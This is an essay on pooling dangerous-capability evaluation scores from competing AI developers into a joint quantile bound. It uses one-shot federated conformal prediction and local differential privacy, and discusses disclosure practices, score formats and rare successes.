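# Joint Bounds on Dangerous-Capability Scores from Competing AI Developers: One-Round Quantile Estimation under Local Differential Privacy

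## Dangerous-capability tests, what developers share today, and the terms needed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial-intelligence model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a person carry out a biological or cyber attack. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests themselves and publish some of the results. They keep most of the underlying records, and many of the scores, private.

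Anyone who wants to know how far the industry has got must therefore piece the answer together from separate documents that leave out different things. Instead, each company could add random noise to one number about its results and send the noisy number, once, to a coordinator. The coordinator would then publish a joint bound that a stated share of results, say 90%, falls at or below. No group of developers is known to have tried this. Whether the bound would be accurate enough to be useful depends partly on statistics and partly on what the companies are hiding, and why.

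### From transcript to score

One dangerous-capability test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks a model to troubleshoot problems with laboratory procedures. For each question, a developer gives the model instructions, the question and perhaps some tools, then records everything that follows in a log called the transcript. A grader (a person, an answer key or another model) compares the answer in the transcript with the correct one and gives a mark, called the result. The developer score is the percentage of all the test's questions that the developer's model answered correctly.

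Small choices in how a test is run can change the score a good deal. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI ran an early version of this test in a format where the model picks one correct answer from a list, and its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. So o3 had improved on o1, and the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

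The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation gives a capable model a low score, so developers describe their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Chance affects the score as well. In an example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers is not demonstrably better.

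Some tests have no answer key. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. Each result is one attempt by one novice, and the score is the success rate with access minus the rate without it.

The joint-bound calculations all use the same invented example. Six developers run the same test, and each holds 200 results. Graders give partial credit in whole points from 1 to 100, which makes 100 score bins. The developers want to publish a 90% bound.

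### What developers publish

Most of the public evidence comes from model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish with new models. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers made separate judgements, and all three then settled any disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

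For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, and for 8, at least one met it in full. Each report did much worse on its own. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

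The gaps fell in different places, which makes the reports hard to set side by side. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for it, and only the Gemini report left out how human experts had done. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could not have seen this. (On the virology test the experts had faced the harder answer format, so that comparison is rough.)

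All three reports left the same seven criteria unmet. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none stated concretely what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The sample is small and old, with only three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they had picked companies that were already more open than most, so other developers were probably publishing less.

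Some companies have since released figures they used to keep private. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text before the training that turns it into an assistant. Anthropic followed in December with its own curve. Kaplan (2026) remarked on publishing this kind of data, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that labs rarely share it. But pretraining loss measures general ability, and neither curve shows how a model does on a test for biological or cyber attack.

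### What they share in private

Outside evaluators see more than the public does. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced models, had access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic on how far AI is speeding up AI research, including a private version of the company's August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Redaction was lighter in a pilot exercise earlier that year on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions marked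 in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

Developers also exchange information with each other, through the Frontier Model Forum. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
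- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, for example with biological weapons, in cyber attacks or through a model acting on its own.

A dangerous-capability score would fall into the last category. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. One of these is to inform their own evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

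Outsiders cannot easily judge how much information has passed through this channel. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found the details of implementation and use unclear. Three months later, on 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the agreed kinds, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve good or bad ends, and it planned a pilot with developers outside its membership. The update gave no count of exchanges and did not mention test scores. Members may still have shared scores, but there is no public sign that they did.

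The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Membership* page listed these six in June 2025, and its executive director named the same six to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, has no announcement of a new member after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

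Developers also share information privately with governments. Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What they withhold, and why

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A dataset for measuring knowledge of weapons may need detailed questions and answers on how to make them, so ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked such a dataset instead of releasing it. Publication would also spoil the test, since later models might train on the answers. Transcripts of successful attempts carry the same danger as the dataset. A score alone mostly does not, because it contains no instructions.

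Members of the Frontier Model Forum have worked out a scheme for sharing biology evaluations, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025), which divides an evaluation's contents by audience. The public should get the research question, the general method, the models tested, harmless example tasks and the main findings, such as a model's accuracy. Full threat models, in-depth methods and detailed analysis go only to trusted networks, which can include government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. Specific model weaknesses, training data and private datasets stay with the developer and a few others who need them, such as national security agencies.

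These are recommendations, and several depend on the test's result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. Some of the experts it consulted also wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims its model *lacks* an ability. If developers follow both pieces of advice, they will publish reassuring scores in detail but tend to withhold alarming ones, so the average of the published scores will be too low.

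Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out their elicitation methods because the details would help attackers or are commercially valuable. Many of the Frontier Model Forum's experts wanted full publication, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put high-level descriptions in the tier for trusted networks and suggested that developers might publish something more general, such as the hours they had spent on elicitation. A single score does not reveal the elicitation method, but it is harder to interpret without knowing the method.

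**An unreleased model's ability.** An unreleased model's scores are themselves sensitive, because a rival who knew them would know how far ahead the developer was, and perhaps which line of research had paid off. Anthropic told Axios for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains and tests many exploratory models it does not intend to release. Its staff used one of them, Model 2, heavily for internal work. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. However, Anthropic did publish Model 2's score on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers.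 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the score as 62.8%, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two Mythos models.

**Legal exposure.** The Frontier Model Forum believes that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It warns in particular against schemes in which sharing triggers a duty to report to the authorities, since companies would then rationally share less. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give an agency might become public.

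Adding random noise to a score could let a developer contribute a score for a model like Model 2 without showing rivals the exact result. It might also ease some legal worries. Noise does not protect hazardous transcripts or elicitation methods, but a developer that sends only a score does not share those anyway.

### Quantiles and one-round computation

A quantile is the value at or below which a stated share of results falls. In the ordered results 12, 25, 31, 40, 44, 52, 58, 63, 71 and 90, nine of the ten are at or below 71, so 71 is the 90% quantile. With 200 results, it is the 180th smallest. A quantile is steady because it does not depend on how far the extremes lie from the rest. If the top result were 100 instead of 90, the average would rise from 48.6 to 49.6, while the 90% quantile would stay at 71. For the same reason, a 90% bound gives no information about how high the top tenth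 goes.

In a federated computation, the data stay with their owners, who send summaries to a coordinator. In the one-round (or one-shot) version, each owner sends one message and the coordinator makes no further requests. One round is enough to compute an average exactly. Suppose one developer reports 3 results that add up to 150, another reports 2 that add up to 130, and a third reports 5 that add up to 200. The coordinator divides the total of 480 by the 10 results and gets 48, the same average as if the data had been pooled.

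Quantiles do not combine like this. Suppose three developers have the results {10, 20, 90}, {15, 25, 95} and {70, 80, 85}, and each sends its median, the 50% quantile. The coordinator receives 20, 25 and 80, whose median is 25, but the median of all nine results is 70.

With more rounds, the coordinator could find the true median. It would first ask each developer how many of its results are at or below 50. The total is four of nine, less than half, so the median must be higher, and the coordinator would next ask about 75. Each question halves the range, so seven are enough for 100 score bins. Alternatively, each developer could send its count for every bin in a single message. Both methods work because the developers disclose much more.

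### Differential privacy and randomised response

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a message gives away. Let M be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns data into a message, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible messages,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

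Changing one unit can multiply or divide the probability of any message by at most e^ε. The unit may be a single result or everything that a developer holds, and this choice greatly affects accuracy. Suppose a developer sends a message with probability 10% given its actual data. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so if one unit had been different, the probability of the same message would be between 3.7% and 27.2%. At ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 9.0% and 11.1%, and someone who sees the message learns almost nothing about that unit. A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy but requires more noise.

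Privacy losses from separate messages about the same data add up, which is a strong reason to prefer one round. If a developer answers the seven questions in the search above at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for the whole exchange is only ε = 7, and e^7 is about 1,100. To stay within ε = 1 overall, it would have to answer each question at about ε = 0.14, with far more noise.

In central differential privacy, participants send their true data to a coordinator, who adds noise to the final answer, so they must trust the coordinator. In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise before sending anything, so they don't need to trust the coordinator.

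The simplest local method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions. Suppose the coordinator asks each of the six developers whether its best model scored above 80 on a test. Each developer works out its true answer, flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and sends the result. At ε = 1, it flips the answer with probability 1/3.72, or 26.9%, and sends the truth 73.1% of the time. A "yes" is then 73.1/26.9 = 2.72 times as likely from a developer whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no. That ratio is e^ε, as the definition requires. If a developer's "yes" leaks, the developer can point out that its true answer may have been no.

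The coordinator knows the flip probability, q, and can correct for it. If t of n developers have a true "yes", the expected number of "yes" messages is t(1 − q) + (n − t)q. Setting this equal to y, the number that arrived, and solving for t gives the estimate (y − nq)/(1 − 2q). The estimate is right on average, but with six developers it varies widely, because a single flipped answer changes it by more than two developers. If two of the six have a true "yes", the estimate is 0.8 when two "yes" messages arrive, 3.0 when three arrive, and 5.2 when four arrive.

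The table shows how this changes with ε. If an outsider starts at even odds and then sees a developer send "yes", the second column also gives the outsider's confidence that the developer's true answer is yes. The last column gives the standard deviation of the corrected count, √(nq(1 − q))/(1 − 2q), which measures its typical error.

| ε | Chance that a message is true | Chance of a flip | Typical error in the count, out of six |
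|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 24.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.35 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.20 |

At ε = 0.1 the count is useless. At ε = 5 it is nearly always right, but each developer's message is also nearly always true, so the developers get little privacy. The trouble comes mostly from the small number of participants, since random flips partly cancel out when many people answer. If a million people answered the same question at ε = 1, the typical error would be about 960, or 0.1% of the total, compared with 39% for six developers.

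## What a joint bound on scores could state

In the running example, the six developers hold 1,200 results between them. A developer's overall score is the average of its 200 results. Suppose the six overall scores are 48, 52, 55, 61, 64 and 70. The group could publish three quite different sentences about these invented data:

- a fresh-result bound: "A new result drawn from this pool has at least a 90% chance of being 80 or lower."
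- a next-developer bound: "Another developer like these six has about an 86% chance of an overall score of 70 or lower."
- a danger share: "3% of our results were above 90, the level we agreed in advance to treat as dangerous."

To find the fresh-result bound, imagine all 1,200 results in order. A new result from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,201 possible places among them. It therefore has a chance of at least 1,081/1,201, just over 90%, of falling at or below the 1,081st smallest, which here is 80. The 1,080th smallest would guarantee only 89.9%. The argument needs the results to be exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have been any of the old ones. (The developers do not pool their results, so the coordinator has to approximate this figure from six messages.)

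"Drawn from this pool" means picking one of the six developers at random and giving its model a new task of the same kind. The fresh-result bound therefore describes an ordinary attempt with an ordinary leading model, which is what defence planners need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress in hacking ability to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. If nine tenths of attempts stopped at or before step 20, the advice to businesses could focus on catching intruders in the earlier steps.

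The next-developer bound would help a government decide what to assume about a company outside the group, and so whether to ask for third-party testing before that company releases a model.

The danger share suits a decision with a trigger fixed in advance, such as when to tighten safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should at least disclose whether their models exceed dangerous-capability thresholds set beforehand. A danger share would disclose similar information about the whole group without naming any company. It is also easy to compute, because it is an average of yes-or-no answers, and averages combine exactly in one round.

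Agreeing on the threshold is harder. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI did not say what score would indicate danger, as Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Some developers now publish such levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the level is the expert average, 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and the two older models in the comparison also scored above 0.5, so counting the models above 0.221 would no longer distinguish between the three.

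### Too few firms for a bound on the next one

The next-developer bound guarantees only 86% coverage because there are only six developers. If a seventh developer's score is exchangeable with theirs, each of the seven is equally likely to have the highest score, so the largest of the six existing scores covers the seventh with probability 6/7. With m developers, the probability is m/(m + 1), which is 75% for three developers. Reaching 90% takes nine developers, and 95% takes nineteen.

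*One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for when each participant holds a single score. The coordinator takes the k-th smallest report, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, m is the number of participants and 1 − α is the target coverage. For six developers and a 90% target, the formula gives 6.3, so k is 7. There is no seventh report, so the rule sets the bound to infinity. On a scale that ends at 100, the developers could promise only that the next score will be 100 or lower.

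More testing does not help, because running 20,000 tasks per developer instead of 200 would make the six scores more precise but would not add any scores. The 86% is also an average over all the sets of six developers that might have taken part. The largest of the six scores has a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of falling below the true 90% level, which is the level that nine tenths of such developers would stay under.

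The group could get a 90% figure by assuming that developers' scores follow a bell curve. The six scores have an average of 58.3 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so the usual formula for predicting one more value puts the bound at about 71, or 1.59 standard deviations above the average. But six scores are far too few to check the assumption, especially in the upper tail, where the bound lies.

Exchangeability is doubtful here too, even ignoring differences between the companies, because models improve so quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it later found that two newer models exceeded that trend. A seventh developer that ran the test half a year after the other six would have a much higher than one-in-seven chance of getting the top score.

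Publishing the largest score also reveals the leader's result. Publishing the second-largest would reveal less, but it would bound the next developer's score with a probability of only 5/7, or 71%. The companies would therefore reveal valuable information in exchange for a weak guarantee. The fresh-result bound and the danger share make better use of the 1,200 results, although neither applies to a company outside the group.

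### Which scores suit a quantile

Many dangerous-capability tests have only two outcomes, pass and fail, and a quantile of such results is almost useless. With 200 results, the 90% quantile is "pass" if the model passes at least 21 tasks and "fail" otherwise, so a model that never passes gets the same quantile as one that passes a tenth of the time. If the quantile is "pass", the bound rules nothing out, because every result is at or below it.

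Adding one intermediate grade to a test may not be enough for a quantile to distinguish between models. In a test of whether a model can turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Anthropic gives 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%. The median and the 90% quantile are both 1 for all three models. For tests like this, the developers should publish the success rate, which is a danger share with the threshold just below 1.

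**Graded rubrics.** A quantile can take more values on a finer scale. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, divides an attack into 16 steps that software can check, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 steps in one uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue after stopping early, so developers would have to agree on such prompts before comparing scores. The scale is already becoming too short, because Mythos 5.1 ran arbitrary code in 222 of 410 runs, which would put a 90% bound at the top of the scale.

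Rubrics that rely on human judgement also add variation to the scores. When experts used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical attack, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0.

**Success rates over repeated attempts.** A developer can also run each task many times and record how often the model succeeds. AISI gave a version of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated network attacks. It completed one attack in six of its ten attempts and the other in three. A single pass/fail attempt at each might have shown two successes or two failures by chance. Ten attempts per task allow eleven possible results instead of two, but cost ten times as much to run.

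Success rates on individual tasks can still cluster at 0% and 100%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed success on the rest. The 90% quantile of those success rates is therefore 100%.

Developers must also count attempts in the same way. According to Stein-Perlman, a Google DeepMind model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts. If half the group reported average success and the other half the best of several attempts, the joint bound would be meaningless.

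**Task time horizons.** A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete with a stated probability. METR estimates the human time for each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

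Horizons have a wide range and no fixed maximum, though a set of tasks may not be hard enough to measure the longest ones. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and by mid-2026 two models were succeeding almost every time on the six longest tasks, so the upper limits of their horizons were very uncertain. Horizons also depend heavily on the subject, so all six developers would have to use the same tasks. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

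Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes of human time is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This unevenness matters less for a quantile than for an average, because a quantile depends only on the order of the reports, but it does affect how the developers should choose their bins. If 100 bins covered one minute to a 160-hour working month in equal ratios, each would be 9.6% longer than the one before, and METR considers it hardly meaningful whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

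A bigger drawback is that each model has only one horizon, so six developers with one model each have six in total. A bound on horizons is a next-developer bound, so the 86% limit applies. Graded results and success rates suit the fresh-result bound better because they give each developer 200 numbers.

### Rare successes

A 90% bound does not show how high the top tenth of results are, and the most dangerous successes are among them. In the running example, 119 of the 1,200 results rank above the 1,081st smallest. All 119 could be perfect scores of 100, and the bound would still be 80. They could even all come from one developer, whose model would then succeed completely on 60% of its tasks while the published bound looked reassuring.

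Real tests have this problem too. In a test based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, Anthropic gives a model about 830 starting points in open-source software and asks it to find and exploit a flaw. The top grade is for taking control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 earned it on 17 targets (about 2%), Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. The difference between four and 17 could matter a great deal to an attacker, but it lies entirely within the top tenth of scores.

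Rare successes matter because attackers can try far more often than testers do. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A developer that runs 200 tests has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and the whole group, with 1,200 tests, still has a 30% chance of seeing none. Attackers who make 10,000 attempts after release are practically certain to succeed at least once.

Raising the target from 90% helps only a little. With 1,200 results, the highest probability anyone can guarantee, without further assumptions, that a fresh result will fall within the bound is 1,200/1,201, or 99.9%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go further by extrapolating in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test question draws out a harmful answer, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a line that predicts how the maximum grows with the number of questions. In tests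 on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is useful for such rare events, but the method depends on the ten most extreme values in the data.

Humbert and colleagues apply differential privacy to each single result, so it protects even one rare success. As with randomised response, a coordinator who starts at even odds on whether a developer has seen such a success can be at most 73% sure after reading the developer's message at ε = 1. A better-designed message cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every differentially private procedure.

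The protection weakens as successes accumulate. If each of five successes is protected at ε = 1, the five together are protected only at ε = 5, so a message could in principle reveal the group even though it must obscure each success. A developer that sees a single alarming success would therefore have to report it separately, perhaps under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

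The developers could reply that they don't need to wait for the rare event. If they lower the threshold, the warning moves into the bulk of the data, where it will show up in a quantile despite a little noise. In the running example, 36 results are above 90. Suppose 288 are above 70. An error of ten results would change the count above 90 by more than a quarter, but the count above 70 by only 3%. Anthropic once planned a version of this for repeated attempts, in which a task would count as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It reasoned that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great effort.

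An easier proxy task can have the same effect. Bowen and colleagues tested chemical knowledge with questions too harmless to trigger the models' safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Those scores are spread out and far from both ends of the scale, as a quantile requires. The questions are also less hazardous to share.

The proxy has to rise with the danger, though, and the easiest proxies may not. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. A joint bound on finding crashes would have shown no progress between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though the number of complete takeovers rose from four to 17. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score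 means the design would work in a living cell.

An intermediate grade is a better candidate. Anthropic regards OSS-Fuzz scores above 0.4 as more serious, and passing 0.4 requires more than a crash but less than a takeover. Before adopting that level, the developers could check whether the share of scores above 0.4 rose with the number of takeovers in their own past results.

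## Combining quantiles in one round, without added noise

If the six developers put their 1,200 results in one list, the 1,081st smallest would be a valid 90% bound. Humbert and colleagues' method gives almost the same guarantee when each developer sends just one of its results, once. Its basic version adds no noise, so any loss compared with pooling the results comes from the one-round restriction alone.

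The method assumes that every developer's results come from the same distribution. The running example breaks that assumption because its averages, which range from 48 to 70, differ by too much to be chance. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) warns of severe errors when participants' data differ. The calculations below therefore treat the six models as if they were equally able.

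### The ordering argument

The argument for the 1,081st result comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting a guaranteed range around a prediction. Suppose an analyst runs a house-price model on 200 sales it has not seen and records how far off each prediction was. These errors are the "scores". By the same argument, the next house's error has a 181/201 (90.05%) chance of being no larger than the 181st smallest of them. The analyst can therefore quote each new prediction plus or minus that 181st error. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the range is then wide.

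The rank comes from the same rule as the next-developer bound: 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181. If the N scores are all distinct, the coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(N + 1).

The developers have nothing to predict, so they can skip the predictive model and use their test results as the scores. But conformal prediction requires ranking all the scores together, and no developer can see the others' results.

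One option is for each participant to send a sketch, a compact summary of all its scores. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes how a server can approximate the pooled quantile from these sketches. Medical researchers use tables of counts in a similar way. Becher, Marcus-Kalish and Steinberg (2023), in *Federated Statistical Analysis*, designed such tables for a European platform that requires at least 10 patients in any cell a hospital releases, and found only a modest loss of statistical efficiency. Either approach would show the coordinator the rough shape of each developer's results, whereas Humbert and colleagues ask each participant for a single number.

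### Choosing ℓ and k

The method has four steps:

1. The developers agree on the target coverage, the number of developers (m) and the number of results each will use (n). The coordinator then calculates the coverage of every possible pair (ℓ, k), where each developer would report its ℓ-th smallest result and the coordinator would take the k-th smallest report. In the running example there are 200 × 6 = 1,200 pairs.
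2. The coordinator picks the pair with the lowest coverage that still reaches 90%. A pair with higher coverage would also be valid, but it would give a higher and less informative bound.
3. Each developer sorts its own results and sends the ℓ-th smallest.
4. The coordinator sorts the reports and publishes the k-th smallest.

For six developers with 200 results each, the best pair is ℓ = 178 and k = 5, with a coverage of about 90.03%. Suppose the developers' 178th smallest results are 79, 82, 76, 80, 77 and 78. The coordinator publishes the fifth smallest of these, which is 80.

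Other pairs come close. This table, calculated for the running example, gives the lowest ℓ that reaches 90% for each k:

| Report the coordinator takes (k) | Result each developer sends (ℓ) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 186th of 200 | 90.1% |
| 2nd | 184th | 90.3% |
| 3rd | 182nd | 90.2% |
| 4th | 180th | 90.1% |
| 5th | 178th | 90.0% |
| Largest | 176th | 90.4% |

The two ranks compensate for each other. If the coordinator takes one of the higher reports, the developers can send slightly lower results, and vice versa. The coverages differ a little only because ℓ and k must be whole numbers.

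The coordinator can do the first two steps before anyone has run a test, because they don't use test results. The developers can check the choice of ranks themselves and reuse it for every later test as long as m and n stay the same. Fixing the ranks in advance also stops anyone from choosing a pair because it gives a flattering bound.

Real developers would probably hold different numbers of results, and searching every combination of ranks could then take very long. Humbert and colleagues therefore suggest that each developer use the ordinary conformal rank for its own data, so that the coordinator only has to choose k. In the running example, each developer would send its 181st result and the coordinator would take the fourth smallest report. Coverage would be about 90.6%, roughly half a point higher than with the full search. A follow-up paper by Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024),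 *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, tested the shortcut on 4,000 results spread unevenly over four holders. Average coverage was 90.3%, compared with 90.0% for an even split and a full search.

### Why the distribution of scores does not matter

Let S be a fresh result and Q(ℓ, k) the published bound. If S and all the developers' results are independent draws from one distribution, then

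Pr[S ≤ Q(ℓ, k)] ≥ M(ℓ, k),

where M depends only on m, n, ℓ and k. In words, the chance that a fresh result falls at or below the bound is at least the figure in the coordinator's table, whatever the test and however its scores are distributed. If ties are impossible, the two sides are equal.

A tiny case shows why. Suppose two developers have two results each. Each sends its larger result, and the coordinator publishes the smaller of the two reports. Call the four results 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th in order of size. There are three equally likely ways to divide them between the developers:

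- 1st and 2nd against 3rd and 4th, so the bound is the 2nd;
- 1st and 3rd against 2nd and 4th, so the bound is the 3rd;
- 1st and 4th against 2nd and 3rd, so the bound is again the 3rd.

A fresh result has a 2/5 chance of falling at or below the 2nd of four results and a 3/5 chance of falling at or below the 3rd. The coverage is the average of 2/5, 3/5 and 3/5, which is 8/15, or 53.3%. The calculation uses only the order of the results, so the coverage would be the same if the scores were bunched together or if the top one were a million times the rest.

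In the running example, the published bound is on average about the 1,081st smallest of the 1,200 results, the same rank as the pooled bound. In any one exchange, it may rank some places higher or lower, depending on how the high results are spread among the developers.

The full proof replaces each result with its position in the distribution, from 0 for the bottom to 1 for the top. This leaves the order unchanged, and for any continuous distribution the positions are uniform between 0 and 1. Let t be the position of the fresh result. A developer's report is below t if at least ℓ of its n results are, which has probability

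p(t) = Σ C(n, i) tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from ℓ to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i results from n. The published bound is below t, and so misses the fresh result, if at least k of the m reports are below t. Averaging over every position the fresh result could take gives the miss rate:

1 − M(ℓ, k) = ∫₀¹ Σ C(m, j) p(t)ʲ [1 − p(t)]ᵐ⁻ʲ dt, summed over j from k to m.

The original distribution appears nowhere in this formula.

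The running example has ties, because there are 1,200 results but only 100 possible scores. Ties can only raise the coverage. If the bound is 80 and 1% of all results are exactly 80, the bound covers all of them, and the true coverage could be up to one percentage point higher than M. The bound is then slightly conservative but still valid.

### Sending maxima, or averaging the reports

It might seem simpler for each developer to report its best result, so that ℓ = n. The coverage then has a short formula:

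M = Γ(k + 1/n) Γ(m + 1) / [Γ(k) Γ(m + 1 + 1/n)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the product of j/(j + 1/n) for every j from k to m. If the coordinator takes the smallest of the six maxima, k is 1 and the coverage is

(1/1.005) × (2/2.005) × (3/3.005) × (4/4.005) × (5/5.005) × (6/6.005) = 0.988.

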